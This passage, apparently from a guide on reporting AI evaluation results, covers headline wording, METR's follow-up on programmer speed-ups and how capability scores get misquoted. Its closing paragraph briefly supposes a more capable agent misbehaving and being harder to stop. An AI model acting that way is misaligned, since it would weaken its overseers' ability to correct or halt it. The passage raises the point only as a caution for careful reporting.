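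"Leading AI agent missed 70% of changed plans in October test" is accurate and about as short as a misleading headline. The author can encourage such a headline by putting the main qualifications in the same sentence as the result: "In October 2026, Q missed 70% of mid-project changes, a rate that will probably fall below half by the end of 2027." If an editor cuts the forecast, the sentence still includes the correct agent and date.

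### Reports of rapid progress

Authors who report progress should separate the same four claims, as METR's follow-up to its study of programmers shows. METR (2026) reported in February that ten of the original programmers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. METR called these figures "only very weak evidence" of the size of any improvement, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study for this reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger.

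*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that posts soon announced that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. The posts had turned an unreliable estimate for ten people into a general finding. People who still cite the 19% slowdown as a fact about AI make a similar mistake, since it came from tools of early 2025. People trying to show that AI is useless or that it is advancing rapidly could quote METR accurately and still mislead.

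Bowman applies the reporting rule only to failures, because developers usually preserve successes in the next model and try to fix failures. A report of success therefore goes out of date more slowly, but it needs to state how many attempts the system made, how much help it had and what the work cost. The 16.1% score on the Remote Labor Index, for example, depended on a second agent that sent poor work back. The author should also distinguish capability from danger. If next year's version of Q notices 95% of changed plans, it will be more useful to an office and harder to stop if it misbehaves, but the score won't measure whether it is more likely to misbehave.
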